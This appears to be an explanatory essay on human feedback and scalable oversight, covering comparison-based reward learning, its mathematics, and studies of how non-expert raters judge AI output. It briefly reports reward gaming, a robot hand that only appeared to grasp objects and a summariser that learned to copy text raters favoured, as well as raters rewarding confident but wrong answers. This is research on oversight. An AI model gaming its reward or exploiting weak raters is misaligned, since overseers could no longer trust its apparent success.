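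Researchers still disagree about how hard the overall problem is. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution. Yudkowsky expects that current institutions cannot align systems far more capable than people, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. But Irving does not claim that experiments have settled the matter. One problem he studies is obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that nobody can locate. In an online comment, he wrote that experiments on scalable oversight have been too underpowered to detect this problem. Their failure to find it is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

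Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, also sees limits to better judging. Introducing an interview with him in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects better graders (the people or programs that score an AI system's work) to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, a system far more capable than they are.

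### Making work easier to check

The gap between producing and checking is not fixed. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on why some tasks are easier to train AI systems for, gives examples in both directions:

| Task | Producing a solution | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Many attempts against the constraints | Trivial |
| A website like Instagram | Years of work for a team of engineers | Quick, for any layperson |
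| The sum of two 900-digit numbers | Routine arithmetic | About as much arithmetic |
| An essay with many factual claims | Less work than checking it, in some cases | Each claim needs its own check |
| A new diet | One sentence | Years of study |

A layperson can see that a website's photos upload and its comments appear, but not whether it leaks passwords, because ruling that out means considering every possible attack. The same piece of work can have some qualities that anyone can judge and others that only a specialist can. If raters judge the whole by the qualities they can see, an agent has no reason to improve the others.

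Wei's most useful suggestion is to do some of the checking in advance. Anybody with an answer key can mark a mathematics competition, and a programmer with a good set of tests can check a program without reading it, which is how coding-practice sites check submissions. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it faster to mark "name a Dutch soccer player", but an answer missing from the list might still be right.

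Using an answer key or a set of tests is probably the most direct way for non-experts to judge expert work. An expert prepares it once, and other people or programs can then apply it to any number of attempts. An answer key requires somebody to know the answer already, so it is no help with a problem that nobody has solved. Tests only require somebody to know what would reveal a bad answer, but they cover only the failures that their author thought of.

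A program can check proposed solutions to some unsolved problems. Google's AlphaEvolve system generates many candidate solutions and checks each one. Wei's example of a suitable problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can confirm that a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon to see whether it beats the previous record, but proving that it is the smallest possible would require showing that no other arrangement fits in a smaller one.

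Wei proposes a "verifier's law": how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, people can check many at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. The Hopper's backflip has the first two properties. A reward model adds two more, since it can score any number of clips and does so on a continuous scale. How closely those scores track quality still depends on the raters.

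As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have few results on tasks that are hard to verify, and they cannot tell from successes on easy-to-verify tasks how much verifiability contributed.

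### A test case: 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics should be one of the best fields for Assumption 2, because a reader can check the steps of a proof. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

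A manuscript with a Lean proof can be far easier to check than to produce. In *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, the notes to a podcast episode, Shapira mentions an even more extreme case, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic's model Claude produced. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take about 150 days. A computer can check the proof instead, and the person running the check need not understand any of it.

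That person still has to trust the checker. Shapira's notes also refer to a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks the steps, which allowed a proof of "False". Any statement follows from a contradiction, so someone who exploited the bug could have obtained a valid-looking proof of anything. The damage is limited because programmers can fix the kernel once and rerun all the proofs, or check them with a separate program. Still, even an exact test relies on the assumption that some piece of software has no hidden flaw.

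The theorem the computer checked must also be the one the manuscript claims to prove. This is fairly easy to confirm for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. A careful reader with school mathematics could compare that with the formal version. OpenAI's collection also includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. Most people don't know what that result means, so they couldn't tell whether a formal statement of it used the right definitions. For results like this one, a computer can check the proof, but a non-expert still needs an expert to check the statement.

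The manuscripts without formal proofs need human referees. If a specialist needed 20 hours for each of the 722 manuscripts, refereeing them all would take over 14,000 hours, about seven years of full-time work. The actual total would be smaller because many have Lean proofs, but few people are qualified to referee any one of them. Writing a proof may well be harder than checking it, as Assumption 2 would predict, but a non-expert can do neither and can judge only whether the manuscript looks like mathematics.

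## How comparisons train an agent, and what the 2017 experiments showed

A rater who recognises a good backflip still has to express that judgement in a form the agent can be trained on. Reinforcement learning needs a number for every step, so for years before 2017 researchers asked raters for numbers. The difficulties they met help explain why the 2017 experiments used comparisons instead.

### Scores, and the trouble with them

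*TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"; Knox and Stone, 2008) trained an agent to play Tetris directly from human feedback. A person watches the agent place blocks and presses one key to approve of a placement or another to disapprove, pressing more than once for emphasis. A model learns to predict this feedback for any position and move, and the agent plays the move with the highest predicted approval. By its third game the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average, learning about ten times as fast as the best agents that had no human trainer.

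TAMER leaves credit assignment, or working out which action earned a reward, to the trainer. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that an attentive person considers the long-term effects of a move, so the agent only has to seek immediate approval. They also made the central argument of the 2017 proposal, using the example of a simulated helicopter that only an expert can fly but that a non-expert may be able to judge.

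Knox and Stone's experiments did not go that far. They recruited some of their Tetris trainers from outside computer science, read them the instructions aloud and gave them about ten minutes of practice, but most people can play Tetris. They wrote the instructions for the other task, getting a car up a steep hill, for AI students and postdocs, who first drove the car themselves until they knew what a near-optimal run looked like. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later extended the method to agents that learn from screen images. Its agents ended up playing the Atari game Bowling better than the people who had trained them, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021).

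Scores are hard to train on because their meaning can change. Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves and so praise the same move less. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some trainers mostly rewarded good actions and others mostly punished bad ones. Silence could mean approval or disapproval, depending on the instructions. An algorithm that misinterprets the feedback may never settle on a good policy. People also cannot label individual actions fast enough for a task like the Hopper, which takes 125 actions per second. They can keep up when actions come several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second.

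Shifting standards affect comparisons less than scores, because a rater who has become stricter is stricter about both clips. Christiano and colleagues report from experience, not from an experiment, that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. They did test whether comparisons would still help if people could score perfectly, by having a program that knew the true reward give the feedback. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on the program's comparisons worked much better than one trained on its exact scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

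### The algorithm

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its simulated world, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a rater, who can answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. A second program trains the reward model on the answers collected so far, and the updated model goes back to the agent.

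These processes run in parallel, so the agent continues to practise while the rater is thinking, and its reward changes as answers come in. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show the random movements of an untrained policy. The rate of questions then falls to half its initial level after 2 million steps and a quarter after 6 million, so the rater answers most often early in training but continues to see the agent's current behaviour.

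The reward model has to give a number to each step, but the rater only chooses between whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of the predicted rewards over all the steps in each clip. The predicted probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is then

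$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Suppose the predicted totals are 2 and 1. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the probability is $7.39 / 10.11 \approx 0.731$. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Elo chess ratings work the same way, and a difference of 1 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Taken literally, the formula implies that a rater almost never makes a mistake when one clip is much better. With a difference of 10, the worse clip should win about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people press the wrong key more often than that, however obvious the answer is. The algorithm therefore assumes that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability in the example to

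$$0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.708$$

Training makes the predictions fit the answers by minimising a loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 if the rater chose clip 1 and 0 if they chose clip 2, $\mu_2$ is the reverse, and both are one half for a tie. The algorithm discards any pair the rater could not compare. In the example, the loss is 0.345 if the rater picks the clip with the higher total and 1.231 if they pick the other. The allowance for random answers also limits the effect of a single mistake. When the totals differ by 10, a wrong answer adds about 3 to the loss. Without the allowance, it would add 10, and fitting it might distort the reward model's other predictions.

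Training turns a judgment about a whole clip into rewards for its individual steps. Leaving out the allowance for errors, the derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted reward at any step of the chosen clip is $-(1-\hat P)$, or $-0.269$ in the example. Training therefore pushes the predicted reward up equally at every step of the chosen clip, and down equally at every step of the rejected one. The network cannot learn from one answer which moment of a backflip mattered. But if a movement appears in many chosen clips and few rejected ones, its predicted reward is pushed up more often than down, and the network learns to give it a high reward.

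The algorithm trains several reward models, usually three, each on its own random resample of the answers. For each model, it holds back about 37% of the answers to check that the model has not merely memorised the rest. It puts the models' outputs on a common scale and uses their average as the agent's reward.

Disagreement between the models also determines which clips the rater sees. The program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the models' predictions vary most. If the models give the left clip a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning, the pair is worth showing to the rater, because either answer will contradict one model's confident prediction. If all three give it 0.5, the program skips the pair because the predictions do not vary, even though the answer is completely uncertain. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation. Ideally,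 the program would estimate how much each answer is likely to improve the agent.

### Results on tasks with a hidden score

The main experiments used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, all of which already had a reward function or a score. Christiano and colleagues hid these from the agent and used them afterwards to measure performance. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen. Contractors compared the clips, taking three to five seconds per answer on average. In parallel runs, a program replaced the contractors and always preferred the clip with more true reward.

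On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to the level of agents trained on the true reward. The contractors' answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model makes learning easier by also giving some credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward.

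On one robot, the four-legged Ant, people taught the agent significantly better than the program did. They had been told to prefer an Ant that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal, so some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote that instruction. The official reward function also has a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus worked less well.

The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, agents trained on the contractors' answers mostly did about as well as agents trained on the program's answers, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. The researchers suspect that the contractors' answers were less effective because contractors made mistakes, those working on the same run were inconsistent with each other, and they labelled in bursts that concentrated the answers on a few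 stages of training. In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, even agents trained on the program's answers never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, though they improved substantially.

In *Q\*bert*, a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on contractors' answers never got past the first level. An agent trained on the program's answers eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the reward model was able to learn the game from comparisons. The problem was more likely that the contractors couldn't make out enough in 1.7 seconds, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing. Leike and colleagues give a harsher verdict in DeepMind's post than the paper does, saying that the method failed to work at all in *Q\*bert* and *Breakout*.

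In *Enduro*, by contrast, the agent trained by contractors did better than one trained on the real score with a standard algorithm called A3C, and roughly matched published results from another, DQN. The player scores by overtaking other cars, which an agent acting at random rarely manages, so a program that compares early clips by score alone has little basis for choosing between them. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

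These comparisons between people and programs are rough. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, while the other results average three runs on Atari and five on the robots. One contractor on the Hopper task departed from the usual labelling schedule, which made that agent's progress irregular. A difference on any one task could easily be luck, but the overall pattern is more convincing: people taught nearly as well as a perfect judge on most tasks.

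### Removing parts of the method

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time, with the program answering the questions. When they collected all the answers at the start of training, the *Pong* agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It would hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely.

Human error played no part in this, because the program answered using the true score. The cause was the early clips, which came from an untrained agent that presumably missed most balls and almost never won a point. The reward model could learn from these clips that missing is bad, but it learned little about winning. As the agent improved, it reached situations unlike any in the clips already compared, and the reward model had to extrapolate. Raters therefore have to stay available throughout training,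 as the later Atari experiments confirmed.

Comparing clips also worked much better than comparing single frames, which on the robot tasks would have required far more answers for the same result. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The experiments used the shortest clips for which this was true. That is a sensible use of a rater's time when judging a robot that is running, but it assumes that the quality of the behaviour is visible within a second or two.

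Carefully choosing which pairs to show the rater mattered less than one might expect. On some tasks, the agent performed worse when the rater saw pairs on which the models disagreed than when the pairs were chosen at random.

### What the feedback cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing for the same training run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the feedback further was already bringing diminishing returns, since even free comparisons would have cut the total cost by only a little over half.

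This is good evidence for the second premise, that judgements can cheaply become a training signal, but the cost depends on the third premise. Five hours from a specialist at $100 an hour would cost $500, twenty times as much as the computing. The method is cheap when nearly anyone can judge and each judgement takes a few seconds.

According to OpenAI, the comparisons for the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. At 1.5 seconds per clip, 900 pairs amount to 45 minutes of footage, around one per cent of that experience. Writing a reward function by hand took two hours, which suggests that comparisons may be more efficient, but this evidence rests on one formula, and the people who judged its result had developed the comparison method. The comparisons would also have been harder to collect without a system that took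 other people far longer than two hours to build.

### Who taught which task

The 2017 experiments used different teachers for different purposes:

| Task | Who compared the clips | Reward function already known? | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six robot tasks | Contractors | Yes | 700 each |
| Reacher and Cheetah (robots) | An author | Yes | 700 each |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | Yes | 5,500 each |
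| Hopper backflip | The authors | No | 900 |
| Half-Cheetah moving on one leg | The authors | No | 800 |
| Staying level with other cars in *Enduro* | The authors | No | About 1,300 |

The contractors did not know the simulated environments or the algorithm, but Christiano and colleagues told them in writing what counted as good behaviour. The general rule was to select the clip "in which better things happen". For the Hopper, the first priority was for the joint nearest the pointed end to move to the right, and the height of that joint broke ties. For Reacher, a robot arm, spending part of the clip near the target and part far away counted as worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging it.

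Someone who knew the true reward function could write such criteria fairly easily. The contractors showed that people without special knowledge can apply the criteria quickly and accurately enough to train an agent. They had much less opportunity to show that they could set a goal themselves or recognise quality that nobody had described to them.

The authors themselves supplied new goals. The Half-Cheetah that moved on one leg and the car that kept level with other cars are fairly good evidence that comparisons can convey a goal for which no reward function exists. But without a score, the researchers could only judge these behaviours by watching them, and the same project had produced a robot hand that only appeared to grasp things. The contractors' instruction sheet also covers the *Enduro* variant, so some contractors may have worked on it, but the paper credits the authors with the feedback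 behind the published results.

Leike and colleagues wrote in their post that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough in some cases, including for new behaviours such as a backflip. The researchers could not demonstrate a backflip themselves, but they are poor stand-ins for ordinary users because they had designed the algorithm and knew what sort of feedback would help it.

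Contractors taught some robots to move in ways that nobody can demonstrate, but those tasks had a known reward and a written criterion. Only the researchers themselves taught tasks that were hard both to demonstrate and to specify. The paper therefore did not test non-expert teaching on the kind of task the researchers had proposed it for.

### Fewer comparisons, and other raters

Later work on robots reduced the number of comparisons considerably. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, began with the problem that an untrained robot's flailing gives a rater almost nothing to judge. Before anyone answers a question, their agent explores on its own for a reward of

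$$r^{\text{int}} = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

where $s$ is its current state and $s^k$ is the $k$-th most similar state it has visited. The reward is high when the agent is somewhere unfamiliar, so it learns to move in varied and fairly coherent ways. The first clips that a rater sees then differ enough for a comparison to be informative.

PEBBLE also makes better use of the agent's experience. The 2017 algorithms learned only from recent behaviour, partly because a changing reward model makes old rewards out of date. PEBBLE stores everything the agent has done and recalculates all the rewards whenever the reward model changes. With 1,400 answers on simulated walking and running tasks, it matched an agent trained on the true reward with the same learning algorithm. A rebuilt version of the 2017 method received at least as many answers, but did worse than an agent trained on the true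 reward with that method's learning algorithm.

A program supplied those answers. In a separate set of experiments, Lee and colleagues rated the clips themselves, using one-second clips and at most an hour per behaviour. They taught the Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, or 100 seconds of footage, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They used another 200 to teach a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, after an agent with the standard reward function had achieved the maximum score by walking on one. They describe the work as a step towards letting anyone, including non-experts, teach robots, but as in 2017, the researchers who had built the system taught the new behaviours themselves.

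More recent studies have recruited other people. In a user study for *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing which pairs of behaviours to compare, participants answered six questions per task, each comparing two robot routes or arm movements. *CRED* recovered the intended reward function more consistently than the alternative methods, and participants found its questions easier and less mentally demanding. These results suggest that non-experts may need to answer only a few questions, but the goal still came largely from the researchers, who told participants, for example, that a route across grass might use more energy. The researchers thought that a few poor results might have come from people who did not follow the instructions.

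Other work on real robots infers preferences from human corrections. In *OHP-RL* (2026), which tests three tasks, a person intervenes when a robot arm is about to do something undesirable, and the algorithm treats the intervention as a sign of what the person prefers. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applies a related idea to five tasks, from pressing a button to assembling parts. It starts from 20 demonstrations of each task and reduces average training time from 80.7 minutes with an earlier method to 63.0. A person who can demonstrate a task and take over partway through can teach more efficiently than one who can only watch. This is useful for factory work but offers little help with tasks that are hard to demonstrate, such as a backflip.

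*Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers compare clips after a short practice round. The interface showed each clip's true total reward above it to help with close decisions, so the answers do not reflect human judgement alone. Even so, the paper reports that in some pairs most of the volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. If people choose the lower total even when they can see both totals, the formula at the centre of the 2017 method may misdescribe what they are judging.

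### What a choice between clips measures

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that raters prefer the clip that contains more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this seems clearly wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The second clip has less total reward because only it contains damage, but most people would probably say it shows better driving.

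They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that an agent could still collect starting from state $s$. If the outcomes of actions are certain, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and loses one point per step, so $V^* = -5$. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal. It loses two points and ends three steps away, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. In another clip it takes two steps away from it. It again loses two points but ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. Both clips have a total reward of $-2$, so the usual formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. Using regret instead of total reward gives the first clip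 a 98% chance.

To find out which model describes people's choices better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. The participants learned the rules of a delivery game on a grid, in which a van gains or loses money on its way to a destination, and then compared clips of the van. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. Regret predicted these answers better than total reward did, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means that the typical probability each assigned to the participant's actual choice was about 57%, 54% and 50%.

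With small sets of answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model. Large sets were enough for both. But the researchers had collected a second batch of answers solely to help the total-reward model, and without that batch, that model led to worse driving than acting at random.

The total-reward model has another weakness. Its predictions stay the same if the same amount is added to the reward for every step, as in the example with totals of 102 and 101. This is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long. But if reaching the goal ends the attempt, changing the reward from $-1$ to $+1$ per step turns an agent that hurries to the goal into one that avoids it forever. The 2017 team had removed early endings from its tasks, which also protected its agents from this problem. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on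 regret would always be enough to identify the best behaviour, but that even an unlimited number based on total reward might not be.

Regret may also explain some of the earlier results. The *Enduro* contractors gave credit for approaching a car before overtaking it, and later contractors on *Montezuma's Revenge* preferred clips where the character seemed to be heading somewhere promising. Both groups were apparently judging where the behaviour was leading as well as what happened in the clip. The 2017 instructions discouraged this by telling Atari contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what they saw, which should bring their answers closer to the formula.

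If people do judge by regret, a reward model learns something closer to a judgment of an action that already includes its consequences than to a reward. TAMER was built on the assumption that trainers give this kind of judgment. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the effects of treating such judgments as ordinary reward. Most developers still assume that people judge by total reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes that assumption's appeal to its simplicity and the amount of research that already builds on it, and notes that the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either the total-reward or the regret assumption.

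The regret model also makes the demanding assumption that a rater knows how good the best available behaviour would have been, or at least recognises it on sight. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true in fields where the rater has less expertise. In the delivery game they deliberately made bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to work out, and regret still fitted the answers better. But the participants had first been taught the rules and had driven the van themselves. A non-expert who compares two medical treatment plans has had no such lessons, and may have little idea what either plan will lead to.

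## What raters without expertise can and cannot supply

"Non-expert" covers several gaps that have different remedies. A rater may not know what the developer counts as good behaviour, may lack the skill to do the task, or may lack the subject knowledge and experience needed to tell a sound result from an unsound one. The contractors of 2017 lacked the skill to make a robot hop, but a person without medical training who compares two treatment plans is in a worse position because they also lack subject knowledge.

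A rater may lack the skill to perform a task, knowledge of its subject, or knowledge of what the developer wants. A retired football coach can no longer play but still knows the subject. A doctor on her first day of rating a chatbot's answers knows the subject but not whether the developer prefers brief or thorough answers. Once the 2017 contractors had read their instruction sheet, they lacked only the skill to perform the task, because anybody can see whether a joint has moved to the right.

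Raters' lack of skill does no harm by itself, and written criteria can usually give them the goal. It is much less clear whether written criteria can also give them knowledge of the subject, which the third premise requires for most of the work that developers now want from language models.

### Teaching raters the goal

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, paid about 100 people from a wide range of professions, none with experience in robotics or reinforcement learning, to judge clips of simulated robots, video games and cars. The researchers gave each rater a description of the task, standards for judging it and five example judgements with detailed explanations. They also mixed in questions they had answered themselves, and discarded the work of raters who got too many of these wrong.

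The researchers tested raters on a left-turn task in a driving simulator to see how much each measure helped. Raters who had only the task description agreed with the researchers least. Worked examples raised agreement significantly, and filtering out raters who disagreed with the researchers raised it again, to 98%. That filter was bound to increase agreement, so it partly explains the 98%, but the examples helped even without it.

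The raters' judgements were also good enough to train on. Across three driving tasks, agents trained on them succeeded 71% of the time on average. The average was 70% for agents trained on a hand-written reward function that balanced eight factors, and 63% for those trained on comparisons generated by a program. On simulated walking robots, a hand-written reward function did better than the raters' comparisons, averaging a score of about 82 against 69 to 73, depending on the type of reward model.

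Driving suits this approach because most adults already know what a safe left turn looks like. Raters learned from the instructions which visible details mattered to the researchers. Teaching someone to judge a treatment plan would take a much longer document.

### Random error and shared bias

Raters make mistakes even when they know the goal, and the obvious remedy is to ask several people and take the majority. Suppose five raters judge a pair independently, each with probability $p$ of being right. The majority is right with probability

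$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If $p = 0.6$, the majority of five raters is right with probability $0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$. With 25 raters, the probability is about 85%.

Now suppose the worse answer is longer and looks more thorough, which misleads most people, so each rater is right only 40% of the time. The same formula gives $0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317$, so the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. With 25 raters, the majority's accuracy falls to about 15%. A reward model behaves much like a majority vote here, even if only one person judges each pair, because it averages over many similar pairs.

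Most methods for coping with unreliable raters deal with random error. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, trained robot agents on comparisons from 100 simulated raters, each of whom gave the wrong answer at random in up to 20% of cases. Some also put too much weight on the end of a clip. The researchers kept the predicted rewards within a narrow range and gave more weight to the more confident reward models, which recovered much of the performance they got with a perfect rater. The method would not help if most raters preferred the wrong clip for the same reason.

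Random errors show up as disagreement between raters, but a bias that raters share makes them agree, so a developer needs an outside standard to notice it.

### Two attempts at summaries

OpenAI encountered this problem when it first applied the 2017 method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI chose the best of four summaries, about 60,000 times for each kind of text. They worked from written instructions and about 100 examples that the researchers had judged.

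Raters preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. On both kinds of text, raters preferred an even cruder method, taking the first three sentences of the source, to the trained model.

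Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations for the raters' preference for copying. One is that the instructions were incomplete. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per model on each of two datasets, 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 11 and 20 for a model that had also learned from the reference summaries and paraphrased more. The other explanation is that some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The preference survived a majority vote of three raters, which would be expected if they shared this shortcut. Quality control was also slow. The model trained continuously on incoming answers, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor rater's work by the time anyone identified that rater.

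A year later, a team with many of the same members tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They collected comparisons in large batches, which left time to check them, and supervised the raters much more closely. They paid raters by the hour instead of by the comparison. They also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls, and dismissed the raters who performed worst.

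The written criteria covered six qualities, roughly in order of importance: whether the summary captured the essence of the post, its clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers told raters that there were no firm rules for trading one quality off against another, and that they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback. So even for summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers could not write down the whole goal.

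Both teams measured how often raters agreed with researchers. The 2019 raters chose among four summaries and the 2020 raters between two, so chance agreement differs. The brackets show where each figure falls between chance and perfect agreement.

| | Raters with researchers | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four (Reddit) | 46% (28%) | about 60% (47%) |
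| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two | 77% (54%) | 73% (46%) |

The adjustment is rough, but it suggests that the researchers found the task about equally hard in both years, while the raters came to agree with them much more. By 2020 the raters agreed with the researchers at least as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

Raters preferred the larger 2020 model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after an adjustment for length. Although this is lower than the 96% from 2019, it is a much better result because the researchers now had reason to trust the raters' judgement. On Reddit posts, summaries that copied the opening sentences now did poorly. The raters were not the only reason for the improvement, since the 2020 models were larger and had first learned from human-written summaries.

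The 2019 raters may also have been less wrong than they seemed. Even the closely supervised raters of 2020 preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, and the researchers generally agreed with them after checking. The reference summaries had started out as bullet points, and journalists put the important facts first, so copying was a fairly sensible choice for news, though it was a bad shortcut on Reddit.

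The errors that remained in 2020 look largely random. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority view of three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. A simple model gives nearly the same numbers. If each rater is right 82% of the time, each researcher is right 84% of the time, and all their errors are independent, then a rater and a researcher agree 72% of the time, two researchers 73%, and a majority of three raters and a researcher 78%. This is only a rough check because the observed figures come from different sets of comparisons, and it could not detect a bias that raters and researchers shared.

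None of this tested raters who lacked knowledge of the subject. The posts came only from sections of Reddit that the general public can understand, and every rater could check the summary against the full post.

### Confident wording

Raters who answer general questions about a chatbot's output have no such text to check against. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others assertive. Crowd workers, people recruited online for small paid jobs, marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

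| Tone of the answer | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which actually contained the most. The cautious answers were more accurate, probably because they were shorter and claimed less, but crowd workers marked them down for factual errors most often.

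The usual checks on rater quality would not have revealed this. In an earlier part of the study, crowd workers spotted deliberately mismatched answers over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. Their agreement on factual errors was also good by the researchers' own measure, and the study combined several people's answers for each output.

The "experts" in this study were computer scientists judging product descriptions and recipes for sloe gin, so their main advantage over the crowd workers was probably time rather than knowledge of the subject. The instructions told crowd workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but workers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and their median earnings were over £13 an hour. At that rate, they would have spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Careful non-experts with half an hour might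 have found most of the mistakes.

A separate group of raters scored the same answers for overall quality, and their scores correlated strongly (0.68) with how assertive the answers sounded. In the earlier part of the study, refusing to answer lowered the overall score much more than getting a fact wrong. An overall preference therefore carries little information about accuracy, even though accuracy is part of what most users want.

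### Experts and non-experts judging the same work

Several recent studies have had experts and non-experts judge the same outputs. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the members of each group agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. They differed on 23.6% when pairs that only one group called a tie are included.

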